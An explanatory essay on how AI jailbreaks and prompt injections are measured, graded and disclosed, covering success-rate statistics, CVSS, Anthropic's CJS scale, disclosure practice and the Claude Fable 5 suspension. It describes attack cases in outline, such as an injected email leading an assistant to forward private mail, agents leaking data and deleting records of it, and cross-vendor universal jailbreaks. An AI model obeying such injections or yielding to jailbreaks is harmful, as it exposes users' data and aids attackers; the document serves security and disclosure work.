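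A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, which removes most but not all of the variation. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked.

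Other differences come from changed conditions rather than chance. The vendor may have updated the model or a safety classifier since the researcher's test. The assistant's search may have returned a different old document, or its memory may contain a note from an earlier session. Running the attack a hundred more times doesn't average out these differences, because all hundred trials run under the new conditions.

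Triage staff therefore rely on the model version, settings, dates and trial counts in the report. Each trial should start in a new conversation, since one success in a conversation can make the next more likely. A researcher testing a public product often can't see the temperature or the exact version, but if she gives the time and account, the vendor may be able to look them up in its logs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes system versions, scoring methods and the uncertainty of the results among the details that testers can safely publish.

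The researcher and the vendor also have to agree on what counts as a success. Suppose that in ten trials the assistant sends the private message five times, drafts it but waits for approval twice, and ignores the injection three times. The success rate is 50% if only sent messages count and 70% if drafts count too. Jailbreaks are harder to count, because someone has to judge the answer. *JADES* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring jailbreaks, criticises automatic checks that look for words such as "sure" or measure how toxic an answer is. A model can begin with "sure" and then give useless advice, and a dangerous answer can be polite. Human experts judge more accurately but cost too much for large tests.

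### What a success rate shows

Under OpenAI's safety bounty, the hijacking of a user's agent "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of trials.

Five successes in ten trials look like a rate of 50%, but chance alone could produce that result at many different true rates. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with what the researcher saw. At a true rate of about 19%, she would get five or more successes in ten trials only 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of about 81%, she would get five or fewer equally rarely. The interval therefore runs from 19% to 81%, and the same method gives these results for other tests:

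| Successes | Trials | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 47% to 53% |

With ten trials, a researcher needs at least nine successes before the whole interval lies above 50%. Even 50 successes in 100 don't show whether the true rate is above or below OpenAI's threshold. A programme that demanded certainty would reject many genuine cases. Accepting any five successes in ten would admit weaker ones, since an attack that works 30% of the time succeeds at least five times in ten trials about 15% of the time. If a researcher runs five batches of ten and submits only the best, the chance that it contains at least five successes rises to about 56%. The vendor can guard against this by running its own trials and setting their number in advance.

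### What the 50% threshold leaves out

An attack can be dangerous even if it succeeds far less than half the time. If a manipulation works 2% of the time, the probability that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. After only 35 tries, the chance is slightly better than even.

Someone jailbreaking a model can keep trying until he gets the answer he wants. With indirect injection, the attacker doesn't need to repeat the attempt by hand, because he can send the same email to 10,000 people who use the assistant. At a 2% success rate, he would expect to hijack 200 of their assistants, even though his attack would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

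Rates this low are realistic for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. In November 2026 tests, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%. If attempts were independent and each had the average chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 76% at a rate of 1.4% and more than 99% at 5.7%.

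That calculation can mislead because an average over many attacks doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A 2% success rate could mean that every prompt works one time in fifty, or that one prompt in fifty always works and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who repeated one randomly chosen prompt 100 times would still have only a 2% chance of success, while one who tried 100 different prompts would probably find one that worked. A vendor can tell these cases apart only by repeating each prompt. Real attempts may also depend on one another because the vendor notices the failures and suspends the account.

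OpenAI does not explain why it chose 50%, but a high threshold makes reports easier to reproduce and repairs easier to check. If an attack works half the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed. If it works 2% of the time, the chance is under 10%, so staff would wrongly conclude nine times out of ten that the report was not reproducible. After a repair, five failures in a row are enough to make it unlikely that a 50% attack still works at its old rate, but for a 2% attack the staff would need 149.

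The threshold also filters out accidents. An agent that handles thousands of emails will sometimes send one to the wrong person without any manipulation, and a researcher who searches long enough can find such a mistake and attribute it to her injection. If the mistake occurs in 50% of trials, the injection is almost certainly responsible. If it occurs in 2%, she would also have to run many trials with ordinary emails to show that the agent makes the mistake less often without the injection.

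These are good reasons to require a 50% success rate for a quick review or an automatic reward, but weaker reasons to ignore everything below it. Under this threshold, a researcher who finds a serious hijack that works 20% of the time has an incentive to make it more reliable before she reports it, which delays the report and makes the attack more dangerous. A programme could instead accept a lower rate if the researcher supplies more trials and shows greater harm. For a flaw that exposes a whole mailbox, 20 successes in 1,000 trials would be persuasive evidence if another 1,000 runs with ordinary emails caused no harm.

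### Frequency and damage

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage an attack does when it works. Two injections might each work half the time, but one makes the assistant mark a message as read while the other makes it send confidential mail to a stranger.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents that runs from L0 to L6. At L0, the agent does only what its user asked, or refuses the injection. At L6, it carries out a chain of increasingly severe actions, for example sending content to an outside address and then deleting the record of the message. A program grades each action from the agent's logs by checking whether the action used extra privileges, reached data or systems outside the task, or was irreversible. The run receives the grade of its worst action, unless its actions form an escalating chain, in which case it is graded L6.

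The paper applied the scale to AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which injected text tries to divert an agent. One defence had an attack success rate of zero, but the agent still leaked something across the boundary of its task. This can happen when a test counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's entire goal. A panel of advanced models graded the same runs and mostly agreed with the program, but tended to miss escalating chains. Model judges are convenient for triage, but these were least reliable on the most severe cases.

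### How CVSS scores a flaw

Conventional security usually measures severity with CVSS, which is owned by the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Version 4.0 is the latest, but version 3.1 is still common and its arithmetic is easier to follow. ProperSky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* divides the factors into two groups. Attack vector (the attacker's route to the system), complexity, required privileges and user interaction determine exploitability, while the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability determine impact. A separate metric, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

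Each choice corresponds to a fixed number. When the damage stays within the component, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the forwarding flaw, the attacker works over the internet (0.85), the attack is not complex (0.77), the attacker needs no account (0.85), and the owner has to act (0.62). Exploitability is therefore 2.835. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56) and the other two are zero, so impact is 3.595. The sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5.

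That is a medium score, since high scores start at 7.0. But two of the choices are debatable for a language model. The owner did nothing unusual by asking for a summary, so a reviewer might decide that the attack needs no user interaction. Another might call the attack complex because its success depends on a random draw that the attacker can't control. The same finding could receive any of four scores:

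| | The owner's request counts as interaction | It does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |
| High complexity | 5.3 (medium) | 5.9 (medium) |

Neither complexity value reflects how often an attack succeeds. If a reviewer treats randomness as a complication, an attack that works 2% of the time gets the same complexity value as one that works 49% of the time. Version 4.0 makes interaction less ambiguous by separating the victim's ordinary behaviour from deliberate steps such as dismissing a warning, but it also has no field for success rate.

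A jailbreak fits CVSS even less well. If it doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, its impact is zero, so CVSS scores it zero overall, however easy the jailbreak is. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, recommends CVSS for many AI security findings but not for AI safety, where it argues that customers have their own needs.

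Specialists in other fields have also found CVSS too coarse. *CRESS* (2026), which proposes a scale for attacks on computer chips, compares five cases that CVSS 3.1 rates as medium. CVSS gives the theft of a chip's design and two kinds of malicious circuit the same score of 4.9, while the specialised scale gives the theft 2.17 and the malicious circuits about 4.15. The comparison shows that a general score can hide large differences between attacks, but it doesn't prove that the new scores are more accurate, since the paper is promoting its own scale.

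Even for ordinary software, a high CVSS score doesn't necessarily mean a flaw is urgent. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. Security teams therefore also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a listed flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision tree that takes these factors into account.

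### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the end of June 2026, after a dispute over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a scale made specifically for jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), its partners in drafting the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic published has five levels:

| Level | Meaning |
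|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or "Informational" |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes, add the scores and convert the total to a severity level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to the tools and information an attacker already has, such as vulnerability scanners, published attack software or other public AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches the work of a domain expert or makes experts much faster, and that would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws in a program and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to identify those three.

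Breadth of capability gain measures how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack a technique works for. A technique that works for only one vulnerability scores zero, and a universal jailbreak scores high. Breadth also matters for multi-step attacks, because a broad technique is more likely to help with every step.

Ease of weaponization measures the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works with a single prompt on the first or second try scores high, while one that needs expert prompting and many retries scores low. The success rate therefore affects the grade gradually, whereas OpenAI's rule has a cut-off. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time can still receive a serious rating if its other scores are high.

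Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. The score is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows cybersecurity, and ease of weaponization depends on whether the attacker needs to be good at manipulating language models. A simple prompt that produces beginner-level advice scores high for ease and low for gain, while a delicate technique that makes the model find flaws only top experts could find scores low for ease and high for gain.

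Two rules modify the addition. The first is that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's remark that the scale is "logarithmic in spirit" helps explain why. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, which makes sense for a jailbreak that is both more useful and usable on more targets. But a score of zero stands for a factor of one, so it would not cancel the other factors. Without a special rule, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could earn a high rating just by being widely known and easy to use.

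The other rule is that reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak was much worse in combination with another finding. This corrects a weakness of simple addition, which can rank a dangerous technique below a milder one. A secret and difficult technique that works on one target but provides the greatest possible capability gain might score 4 for gain and 0 on each of the other axes, for a total of 4. A technique that gives attackers only slight help could score 1 for gain and 2 on each of the others, for a total of 7. Reviewers can still give the first technique the higher level.

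Anthropic's example of CJS-4, the highest severity rating, is a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). An SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, because anyone can already look it up.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the tools available at the time affect a flaw's grade. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, logging software that many Java applications use. It became known in December 2021, and NIST gave it a CVSS score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024, *Log4Shell*).

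Anthropic describes three hypothetical cases in which a jailbreak makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other model or tool can find it yet. The jailbreak then gives an attacker something valuable that he could not get elsewhere, so it receives a higher severity level. The third case involves a current model. Log4Shell is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

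The model's output is essentially the same in all three cases, and Log4Shell's CVSS score stays at 10 because an unpatched server is still badly exposed. CVSS grades the flaw in Log4j, while CJS grades how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

*CyberDualEval* (2026) also separates the severity of a vulnerability from the danger of a model's help with it. Its four-level Task Weaponization Score estimates how much work would be needed to turn a minimally adequate answer into an actual attack. Log4Shell, for example, has a CVSS score of 10, but a short demonstration that the flaw exists might leave most of that work undone. A jailbreak that produced only the demonstration would be less dangerous than one that produced a more complete program, which might leave little work to do.

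The example also shows that the date of the assessment matters, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. If a researcher reports a jailbreak on Monday and another company releases a scanner with the same ability on Thursday, a review on Friday could give the report a lower level than a review on Tuesday. A programme that paid according to CJS levels would need to specify which date counts. The rule against lowering a level seems meant to limit reviewers' discretion only within one assessment, so a later assessment that starts again from new scores could still give a lower level.

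### Objections to the scale

CJS covers only cyber misuse, so it can't be used to grade a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a biological weapon. It also doesn't suit the hijacked email assistant. The attacker gets someone's mail, but the model doesn't give him any new skill in attacking computers, so a reviewer who used the scale anyway could score capability gain as zero. CVSS can be used to score the stolen mail, but a jailbreak that leaves the system unharmed gets a zero. A company that makes both chatbots and agents therefore needs either two scales or a broader one.

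The narrow scope makes capability gain easier to measure. In cybersecurity, reviewers can run the public scanners and rival models to see whether they produce the same result. In biology, reviewers would need to know what a person could achieve in a laboratory with and without the model's answer, which is much harder and riskier to test. The same four axes might work for biology, but the scoring rules would have to change.

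Another objection concerns who does the grading. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework run by the companies whose models it grades will face the same doubts as a software vendor that scores its own flaws. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but contest their severity, and that developers alone decide when to update their safeguards.

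Reviewers cannot lower a calculated level, which makes it harder to play down an embarrassing finding, but a vendor that wants a low level can still give low scores on the axes before the level is calculated. A single zero for capability gain ends the process, and vendors and researchers are most likely to disagree about that axis. In the dispute that led to the scale, Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the reported results. Such a finding would support a low level, and outsiders can check it by running the same task on those models if they know the task.

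The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. This would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but a government may have political reasons to exaggerate or minimise a danger, and it would still depend on developers for technical details. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes independent tests by FAR.AI, which tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The leaderboard gives outsiders a vendor-independent measure of the safeguards, but it can't replace the grading of individual reports because it compares whole models.

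The moving baseline is the hardest problem. Under CJS, a jailbreak's severity grade can fall because another company has released a model with weak safeguards. The jailbroken model is as capable as before, and the public may be in more danger, since attackers now have two sources of help. If every developer measures only what its own model adds, each can call its contribution small while the total keeps growing.

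The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, recognised this problem before Anthropic published its scale. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts a fixed baseline, which is consistent but may put a careful developer at a disadvantage, with a moving one, which responds to change but may allow "risk creep". It does not recommend one over the other.

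Supporters of a moving baseline can cite Log4Shell. With a baseline fixed in 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw today would still be graded as serious, and staff would waste time on something every scanner does. Blocking the ability would also hurt defenders, who use models to find and repair known flaws. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

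This argument for updating the baseline is convincing when defenders have caught up, as they have with Log4Shell, but less so when only attackers have gained a new tool. If a rival's jailbroken model can write working attacks on hospital equipment that nobody yet knows how to protect, that doesn't make a similar jailbreak of Claude harmless. Reviewers could record the date and the tools they used for comparison, and keep the original level alongside any later one. Readers could then see that a drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 came from a change in the baseline, and judge whether the world had become safer.

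When a jailbreak's score depends on discoverability, it can fall if the reporter stays silent and rise if the technique is published. That is reasonable if the score is meant to show how urgently the developer must act now, but it is a poor measure of how serious the weakness is, since someone else may find the same technique tomorrow. CVSS avoids the problem by keeping the base score separate from information about available attack tools.

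Resilient Cyber's main technical criticism is that CJS doesn't account for how a model is deployed. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is very different from an identical jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. A model developer can reply that it doesn't know how each customer uses its model and can only grade the technique. Customers would then have to adjust the grade themselves. CVSS already gives them a way to do this, but Resilient Cyber observes that most organisations never do. If the maker of an email assistant copied Anthropic's level unchanged, it could therefore badly underestimate a jailbreak that also gave the user access to other people's mailboxes.

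### Other severity schemes

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is broader. It scores AI flaws in general numerically, including data poisoning and misbehaving agents, and began with OWASP's list of core risks for agents. It also includes a decision tree of the kind CISA now uses. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, reports that AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by the time Anthropic published its draft. Its founding members include people from NIST, the US National Security Agency, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so it depends less on a single vendor. Its breadth could make it harder to apply consistently, because reviewers have to compare a poisoned dataset and a hijacked agent on one scale.

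The hijacked email assistant would get a severity rating from Microsoft, which rates injections by their security impact, but not under CJS. A broad jailbreak for cyberattacks could reach CJS-4, but Microsoft would treat the answers it produces as a content issue and assign no severity level. This may change if Microsoft adopts the scale it is helping Anthropic draft.

Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks on all subjects from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases the score on how many models and vendors a tactic affects, how many subjects it works on, and how dangerous the output is. Unlike the CJS score, 0DIN's is higher for tactics that work against several companies' models, which matters to a programme that isn't tied to one vendor. To be eligible for a bounty, a response must also score at least 70% on 0DIN's tests, which measure how much of the forbidden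 content it contains. This threshold is not comparable with OpenAI's 50%, which measures how often an attack works. For some subjects, 0DIN's software looks for weighted signs of relevant technical content. This is more informative than looking for "sure", but an answer could include the expected details and still get an essential step wrong.

The schemes differ mainly in what they grade:

| Scheme | What reviewers grade | Result | Main limitation |
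|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Ease of exploiting a flaw and damage to the system | 0 to 10 | Zero for a jailbreak that leaves the system intact |
| CJS | New cyber abilities for attackers and how soon they could use them | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | No place for other harms or hijacked agents |
| OWASP's AIVSS | AI flaws of many kinds, starting with agents | Numerical score | Still a draft at version 0.8 |
| Microsoft | Security impact of an injection | Severity rating | No severity rating for harmful content |
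| 0DIN | Reach of a jailbreak and danger of its output | 0 to 10 | Checks for content can miss errors |
| *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* | Worst action an agent took | L0 to L6 | No measure of how often it happens |

Vendors could make these schemes more compatible by reporting the findings behind each grade along with the grade itself. For the forwarding flaw, if a vendor reported that the assistant, running on a named model version, sent private mail without approval in 50 of 100 trials, another company could apply its own scale, which it couldn't do from a grade of "high" alone.

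Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. With a shared system, researchers would not have to translate between companies' scales, as Resilient Cyber had feared. The objection about self-grading would remain, because the Forum's members are AI developers.

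## Who is told about a finding, and when

The forwarding flaw in the email assistant may have a success rate and a severity grade, but only the researcher and the vendor know about it. Other companies may sell assistants with the same flaw. Customers might turn off automatic sending if they knew, and a government might want a warning if its staff use the product. But each additional person who learns the technique could misuse it or pass it on.

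### Private reporting, coordinated disclosure and full publication

In private reporting, the researcher tells only the vendor, which decides whether anyone else finds out. Coordinated disclosure also starts with a private report to the vendor, but publication follows, usually after an agreed delay called an embargo. In full publication, the researcher releases everything at once, so the vendor learns of the flaw at the same time as potential attackers.

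Coordinated disclosure suits conventional software because the vendor can usually write a patch. Once customers have installed it, publishing the details does little harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. It suits language models poorly. The same wording may work on several companies' models, so one vendor's fix doesn't protect the others' customers. There may also be no complete fix to wait for. And a jailbreak is often text that anyone can copy, whereas turning a description of a software flaw into a working attack usually takes skill.

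Supporters of private reporting can argue that an embargo makes little sense unless a fix follows, since the technique may be as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day. Some critics of secrecy accept part of this argument. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, write that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media isn't safe, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer reacts. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

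Keeping a technique secret helps only until somebody else finds it. If the chance of that is 10% each month, the chance that it happens within six months is about 47%. Secrecy also achieves less when attackers have alternatives. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. But this finding also supports secrecy, because each newly published technique gives attackers another one to combine.

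A publication date pressures a vendor that might otherwise postpone a repair indefinitely. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had fixed the five flaws the firm named publicly, while many of those it reported privately remained unfixed. Publicity may have hastened the five fixes, but the firm may equally have published those five because fixes were ready. These are also ordinary software flaws, which developers can patch more easily than jailbreaks.

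Full publication is easiest to defend when the vendor can't repair the product. In August 2025 OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models with open weights, so anyone could download and run them. A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X on 6 August that he had broken their safeguards. Dataconomy (2025) contrasts his announcement with a private report to OpenAI, which had just opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for the same models. A private report could have helped OpenAI with its next model, but OpenAI couldn't have changed the copies that people had already downloaded. Publication at least warned anyone planning to build a product on the models. Immediate publication is harder to defend for a model that runs only on the vendor's servers, because the vendor could have added a filter first.

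Researchers can also publish only part of a finding. A report that a named model has a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons lets the public judge the developer's safeguards without giving attackers the prompt. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers may have to withhold a jailbreak prompt even after the embargo ends.

### When several vendors share a flaw

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled flaws that affect several vendors. It takes reports, contacts the affected companies, agrees on an embargo with them and publishes an advisory. In 2025 it followed this procedure for two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on products from most large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

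CERT/CC told five vendors about two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published its advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, on 25 April. Most vendors therefore had 50 days' notice, while X had only 17. The advisory describes both techniques in outline. CERT/CC rated each as low severity on its own, but considered the risk higher because the weakness was widespread.

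DeepSeek was the only company in the vendor list to provide a statement. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability and promised to keep improving its protections. But CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Some may have made changes without giving CERT/CC a statement it could publish. The advisory doesn't show which products were still vulnerable.

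David Kuszmar, who reported the first of the two jailbreaks, later described several such weaknesses in an *IEEE Spectrum* article, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026). According to a summary of the article, they worked on nearly all major language models, and Kuszmar called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research. *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had marked his jailbreak reports "resolved". The researcher says he retested the first of the 2025 jailbreaks a few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, found that the same prompts still worked on Claude, and got no reply to his messages. This is one person's account, and the jailbreak needs an independent retest. If he is right, coordinators need more than a vendor's word that a flaw is resolved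 before they close a case.

Even before chatbots became popular, vendors were slow to respond to flaws their systems had in common. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues reported an attack that used imperceptible changes to text and affected several commercial language systems. Boucher's team received little response, and most providers had not fixed the flaw at the time.

Coordination went better with GhostApproval, a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. A malicious project could mislead a programmer about what she was approving when the assistant asked for permission. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability disclosure project disclose.io, reports that Amazon and Cursor released patches with CVE numbers, and that Google released a fix while its CVE number was pending. Anthropic disputed that the flaw Wiz reported was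 a vulnerability, although it had added related warnings to Claude Code nine days before it heard from Wiz. Augment and Windsurf were still working on the problem when Wiz published.

The flaw was in ordinary software around the model, so most of the companies had a specific flaw to patch. But Wiz had to choose between publishing before the last two vendors, Augment and Windsurf, had finished their fixes and making everyone else wait for them. Publication exposed users of those two products to more risk, but also gave them a reason to be careful with unfamiliar projects.

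A larger embargo group has more chances to leak. If each of eight vendors has a 3% chance of leaking a technique, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%. A coordinator can reduce the risk by giving vendors the full prompts only when they have staff ready to test them. Leaving a vendor out removes one possible source of a leak, but its customers have no protection if somebody else leaks the technique.

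### Non-disclosure agreements and unanswered reports

Researchers who report privately often have to sign a contract. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks, like Anthropic's, requires a non-disclosure agreement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote OpenAI's terms, which cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". They say it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed such an agreement may report the same jailbreak to a second company. The jailbreaks that work on the most models could therefore be the hardest to share with everyone who needs to fix them.

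A vendor has legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Participants may see unreleased safeguards, and a prompt that no longer works on one model may still work on another. But these reasons justify hiding the prompt and the dangerous output more than hiding that a flaw existed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper therefore propose agreements that let researchers notify governments and other affected vendors, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

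Researchers without access to a bounty may get no response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety mailbox evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products, but they got no acknowledgement, couldn't track their reports and had nowhere to explain a technique rather than a single bad answer.

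The two suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to the silence. A company that acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak creates a record that somebody harmed by the model could later use to show negligence. The incentive is plausible, but they admit that an unanswered email could also result from a small team or a badly managed mailbox.

Google says it keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme because they need long-term work across disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a vendor that refuses reports is turning away the examples it needs for a quick partial fix.

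Researchers who have no private way to report a technique may publish it in frustration or sell it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite an earlier warning from Anthropic that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer the black market. Some researchers set a deadline and publish when it passes. Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, a series of reports in August 2025, included unfixed flaws.

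### Pliny's withheld technique

In July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a technique that worked across vendors but was withholding it, a change from his approach the year before. This kept the text away from people who might have copied it and warned companies that their safeguards might share a weakness.

When a researcher announces a weakness but withholds the technique, outsiders can't judge how serious it is without knowing which models were tested, how often the technique worked and what it made them do. Developers also need the technique to fix the weakness. The researcher can keep it from the public and still report it to every affected vendor. If the vendors aren't told either, users remain exposed to anyone who discovers it independently.

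Researchers who withhold a prompt can still make their claim about it easier to check. They could let CERT/CC or a government institute reproduce the result and confirm it in general terms. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short string computed from the text that reveals nothing useful about it. The hash would let them prove later that they had the prompt when they published the hash, but not that the prompt worked.

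### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak report reached the US government, and within days one of the most capable public models was offline worldwide.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They share an underlying model. Anthropic considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and had safety classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests.

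Anthropic had set those classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". By this account, a minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, so a user can get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.

Before Fable 5 was released, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak, and warned at launch that complete resistance was probably impossible. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds, citing the model card, that the UK institute had produced a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within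 days. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

#### The report and the directive

Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report within days of the release. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic mentions only Amazon's report.

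The accounts also differ on how much time Anthropic had to respond. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Reuters' source close to Anthropic said the administration first contacted the company on Friday, 12 June, the day of the directive. Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Neither of Anthropic's public statements gives the date Amazon told it about the technique.

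Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, "wherever located". The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

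Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

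#### The government's reasons and the critics' objections

Lutnick wrote that the models could be used by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration described the source of the jailbreak report as a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials had some reason to act before they knew the technique's full reach, because Anthropic had warned about the model's hacking abilities and the government could restore access later but could not undo a successful attack.

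Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to contain a jailbreak, because the technique would work as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The suspension did contain the jailbreak in practice, but only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners and so cut off both.

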